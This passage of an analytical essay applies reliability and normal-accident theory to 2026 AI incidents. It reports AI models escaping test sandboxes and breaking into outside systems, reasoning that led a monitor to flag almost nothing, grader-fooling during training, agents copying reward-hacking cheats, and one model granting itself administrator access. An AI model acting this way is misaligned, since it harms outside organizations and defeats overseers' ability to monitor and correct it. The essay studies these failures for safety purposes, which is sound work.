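The people La Porte and Consolini studied knew almost everything technical about their work. AI developers do not, and Anthropic's inquiry into its incidents is good evidence of this. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that view and now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. It looked for a single root cause in the models' training and found none.

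The written reasoning had misled the investigators, much as the valve indicator misled the operators at Three Mile Island. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its actions.

A model's reasoning can also mislead other software. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

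AI researchers can study an accident in ways that no reactor operator can. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence available to them. Stronger evidence that the systems were real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself during the real incident but continued the attack in most of its reruns.

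Newer models also did better. In one set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for the later Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. This is progress, although a model that detects a simulation may behave differently outside it. Engineers can evidently reduce a fault before they fully understand it, as the Navy did with early jets, but the Navy lost hundreds of aircraft a year while doing so.

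The technology also changes quickly. Those simulations covered eight Anthropic models. The oldest was still in development in January 2026 and the newest existed by September, so the company produced about one a month. A carrier's crew changes every 40 months, but the ship stays the same. An AI company keeps many of its staff, but what they learned about one model may not apply to the next.

### Competition, money and slack

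Barkett and colleagues think commercial competition and rivalry between the United States and China have reversed the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution must justify a delay. Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 partly supports them. One version had extra training meant to teach it to respect limits. Employees found the version without it much more usable, and that version did only slightly worse in safety tests, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the training a mistake.

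The staff had weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy and little evidence that it helped. Their decision was not reckless, but it put a benefit that users would notice immediately ahead of a risk that the tests could barely detect, much as frequent arrivals took priority at the Washington airport.

The best evidence on the other side comes from before the companies knew about any break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of a training run in February after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its graders. By spring, staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them, so in April the company froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability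 and privacy work. Managers gave up output because of a warning, which is a stricter test of their priorities than announcing that safety comes first.

But the slack was temporary, because the engineers were due to return to their old work after meeting set goals. The effort also missed tests run by contractors, where the break-ins were occurring. And human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. Air traffic controllers also do this when they receive too many alarms.

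OpenAI made its largest sacrifice after the accident. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its biggest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A lack of money does not seem to be the obstacle at either company. It is less clear whether either would accept such delays during a long period without a scandal, while a competitor was catching up.

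### Many trials but few visible failures

AI companies have more test runs than people can read, whereas NASA had too few Shuttle flights to learn from. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among the 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of such records after the fact. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of the seven harmful runs the company eventually found, and a 10 per cent sample would have had about an even chance.

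A small trial gives little reassurance at this scale. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, and at that rate 141,000 runs would include more than 400 failures. The runs are also not independent, since four of the seven harmful ones came from copies of the same model attacking the same company in the same exercise.

Failures in AI development are also harder to see than failures on a flight deck, where everybody notices when an aircraft goes over the side. Someone who steals a password takes only a copy, so its owner may not notice. Companies running a service have an advantage because millions of customers may complain about a bad answer, but customers will not report a break-in they cannot see.

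### Stopping safely

AI developers can safely stop training and testing, which a carrier cannot do with flight operations while its aircraft are in the air. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, without creating a new danger.

Three things limit this advantage. First, somebody has to notice the problem and decide to stop the test. OpenAI's staff noticed something on 27 June but judged that the test need not stop. Second, the model may have left behind something that another model can use. Axios reports that a second OpenAI model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access. Third, stopping a test does not undo harm outside the company, such as the theft of a password.

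OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the Navy's rule for sailors on the flight deck, this favours stopping when people are unsure. Half an hour would have been quick enough in July, because OpenAI thinks its present monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It would have been rather slow for the booby-trapped package, which was online for less than an hour.

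Agents also need a way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. An agent that cannot succeed and has no acceptable way to give up is likely to try something worse. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Both companies now train models on impossible tasks and reward them for stopping. This is probably one of the most useful changes, because it does not depend on anyone watching.

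### Outside scrutiny

Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms and consider the loss of independent oversight the furthest along in AI. AI companies largely define, carry out and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them, as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues propose an investigator like the NTSB, which publishes its findings in full, and evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access.

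The incidents did bring in outsiders. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's case with Redwood Research. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its records for at least eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

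These watchers arrived after the break-ins, and the federal government had played only a modest role beforehand. Reuters described a new federal testing framework as voluntary and said it would not cover models released for anyone to download. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that the announcement then disappeared from the department's website.

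*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outsiders deep access to private information so they can check developers' claims. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that existing checks mostly cover narrow technical subjects. In the summer's events, for example, an auditor who measured only a model's hacking skill would have missed the contractor's open connection, and would not have asked why a team's observation in May never reached the people handling the crash in July.

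Outside testing also creates hazards. Irregular's tests were meant to make AI safer, but they gave the models a way to escape containment. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Perrow's complaint that safety devices add dangers applies here. The answer, though, is to contain the tests better, because a company that did no testing would discover the same abilities after release.

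### AI agents that check one another

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, and some developers hope that agents will catch each other's errors as a carrier's crew does. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) says its design, in which several agents reach a consensus, embodies all five high-reliability habits. It equates one of these, deference to expertise, with combining several agents' opinions. Weick and Sutcliffe meant nearly the reverse, that the person who knows most should decide even when outnumbered.

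Two studies from November 2026 suggest that such checks can fail badly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. Honest agents could fail the test or report it.

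Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time in the first experiment. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work.

On these figures, a vote among agents may give little protection against cheating. Suppose three agents work separately and each has a 7 per cent chance of cheating. The chance that at least two cheat, and so win the vote, is about 1.4 per cent. If the other two first see the first agent's accepted work, and respond at the rates Vaid found, this chance rises to about 7 per cent, which is no better than using a single agent.

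Adding an AI reviewer did not stop the cheating. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. The rejected work still showed them a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, most agents cheated despite a warning.

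Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a competitor. The experiments covered only programming tasks. In most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

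*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task they had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept costs low. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test group had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of them.

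The same model's team did only 3 points worse on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A company therefore cannot use tests of one agent, or even tests of the same team on other tasks, to predict how a team will behave.

In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software, to discover that it harmed patients, and to fix it once they knew. These three differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage across the five models, all of which were Anthropic's. Each programmer agent kept to its own part. Norman suspected something similar of the 100 reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but he had no lone reviewer to compare them with. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

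Having the agents review one another did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system must do to be safe and make one agent responsible for it from the start, with permission to change anyone's work. On a carrier, by contrast, people learn to "own" a problem wherever they find it.

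### Where AI belongs on Perrow's chart

AI development is interactively complex. At OpenAI, many sandboxes that were supposed to be separate shared a software service, and agents turned it into a link between them. Developers infer a model's state from indirect evidence and only partly understand training. A model's reasoning can disable the monitor that reads it. Perrow lists most of these as traits of interactive complexity, and the case for calling AI development interactively complex is stronger than the case for a flight deck, where people can at least see what is happening.

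Coupling varies more. Training is loosely coupled, since a company can pause it for a month or restart it from three days earlier. In Perrow's terms, it is closer to a university than to a reactor. A contained test is loosely coupled too. But once an agent reaches the internet, it can act faster than people can follow, and the slack disappears, as it does in air traffic control when two aircraft lose their spacing.

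A deployed service lies in between. A company can withdraw a faulty model or return to an earlier one, but a single fault reaches every customer at once, and some customers may depend on the service too heavily to lose it suddenly. Coupling tightens as companies let agents make payments, change software or run equipment without waiting for approval. Perrow's theory predicts normal accidents mainly in that kind of use.

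The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google were mostly component failure accidents. Anthropic wrote that checking every path to the internet beforehand could have prevented its break-ins or made them less likely. OpenAI's was closer to a normal accident, because impossible tasks, a shared service, several unknown software flaws and agents that copied one another's goals combined in a way nobody had planned for. It was not purely a normal accident, because staff had seen parts of the pattern weeks earlier.

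### What AI companies could adopt now

Practices that do not depend on understanding the model are the most likely to transfer. Whether a sandbox is sealed is a matter of fact, like the setting of an arresting-gear engine, so a second person can check it before the test begins. Anthropic now asks its contractors to verify this before every evaluation. The second check should use a different method, such as trying to reach an outside address, because two people reading the same configuration file may make the same mistake.

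Companies can also protect people who stop work, as the Navy does. Halting a test wastes computing time, but that loss is small compared with the harm from a break-in. It would be just as practical for companies to share reports of near misses with each other, given how much the July disclosure uncovered. Barkett and colleagues suggest an anonymous, no-fault system like the one American aviation uses.

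Other practices need conditions that AI companies do not yet have. Deference to expertise works on a carrier because a chief has spent 15 years with similar machinery, but nobody has that much experience with models like these. A book of past errors helps less when a new model appears every month. Realistic drills are possible, but Anthropic found it hard to build simulations that a model would mistake for real situations.

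Dietterich's three lessons have held up to different degrees. His hope that AI would watch over the people it works with and halt their work looks premature when a model's reasoning can persuade a monitor not to raise an alarm. Combining different models is still sensible if they cannot copy one another. His advice not to use AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable has held up best, and it applies to tests as well as products. In the summer of 2026, following it would have meant keeping the most capable models out of any sandbox that nobody had checked.
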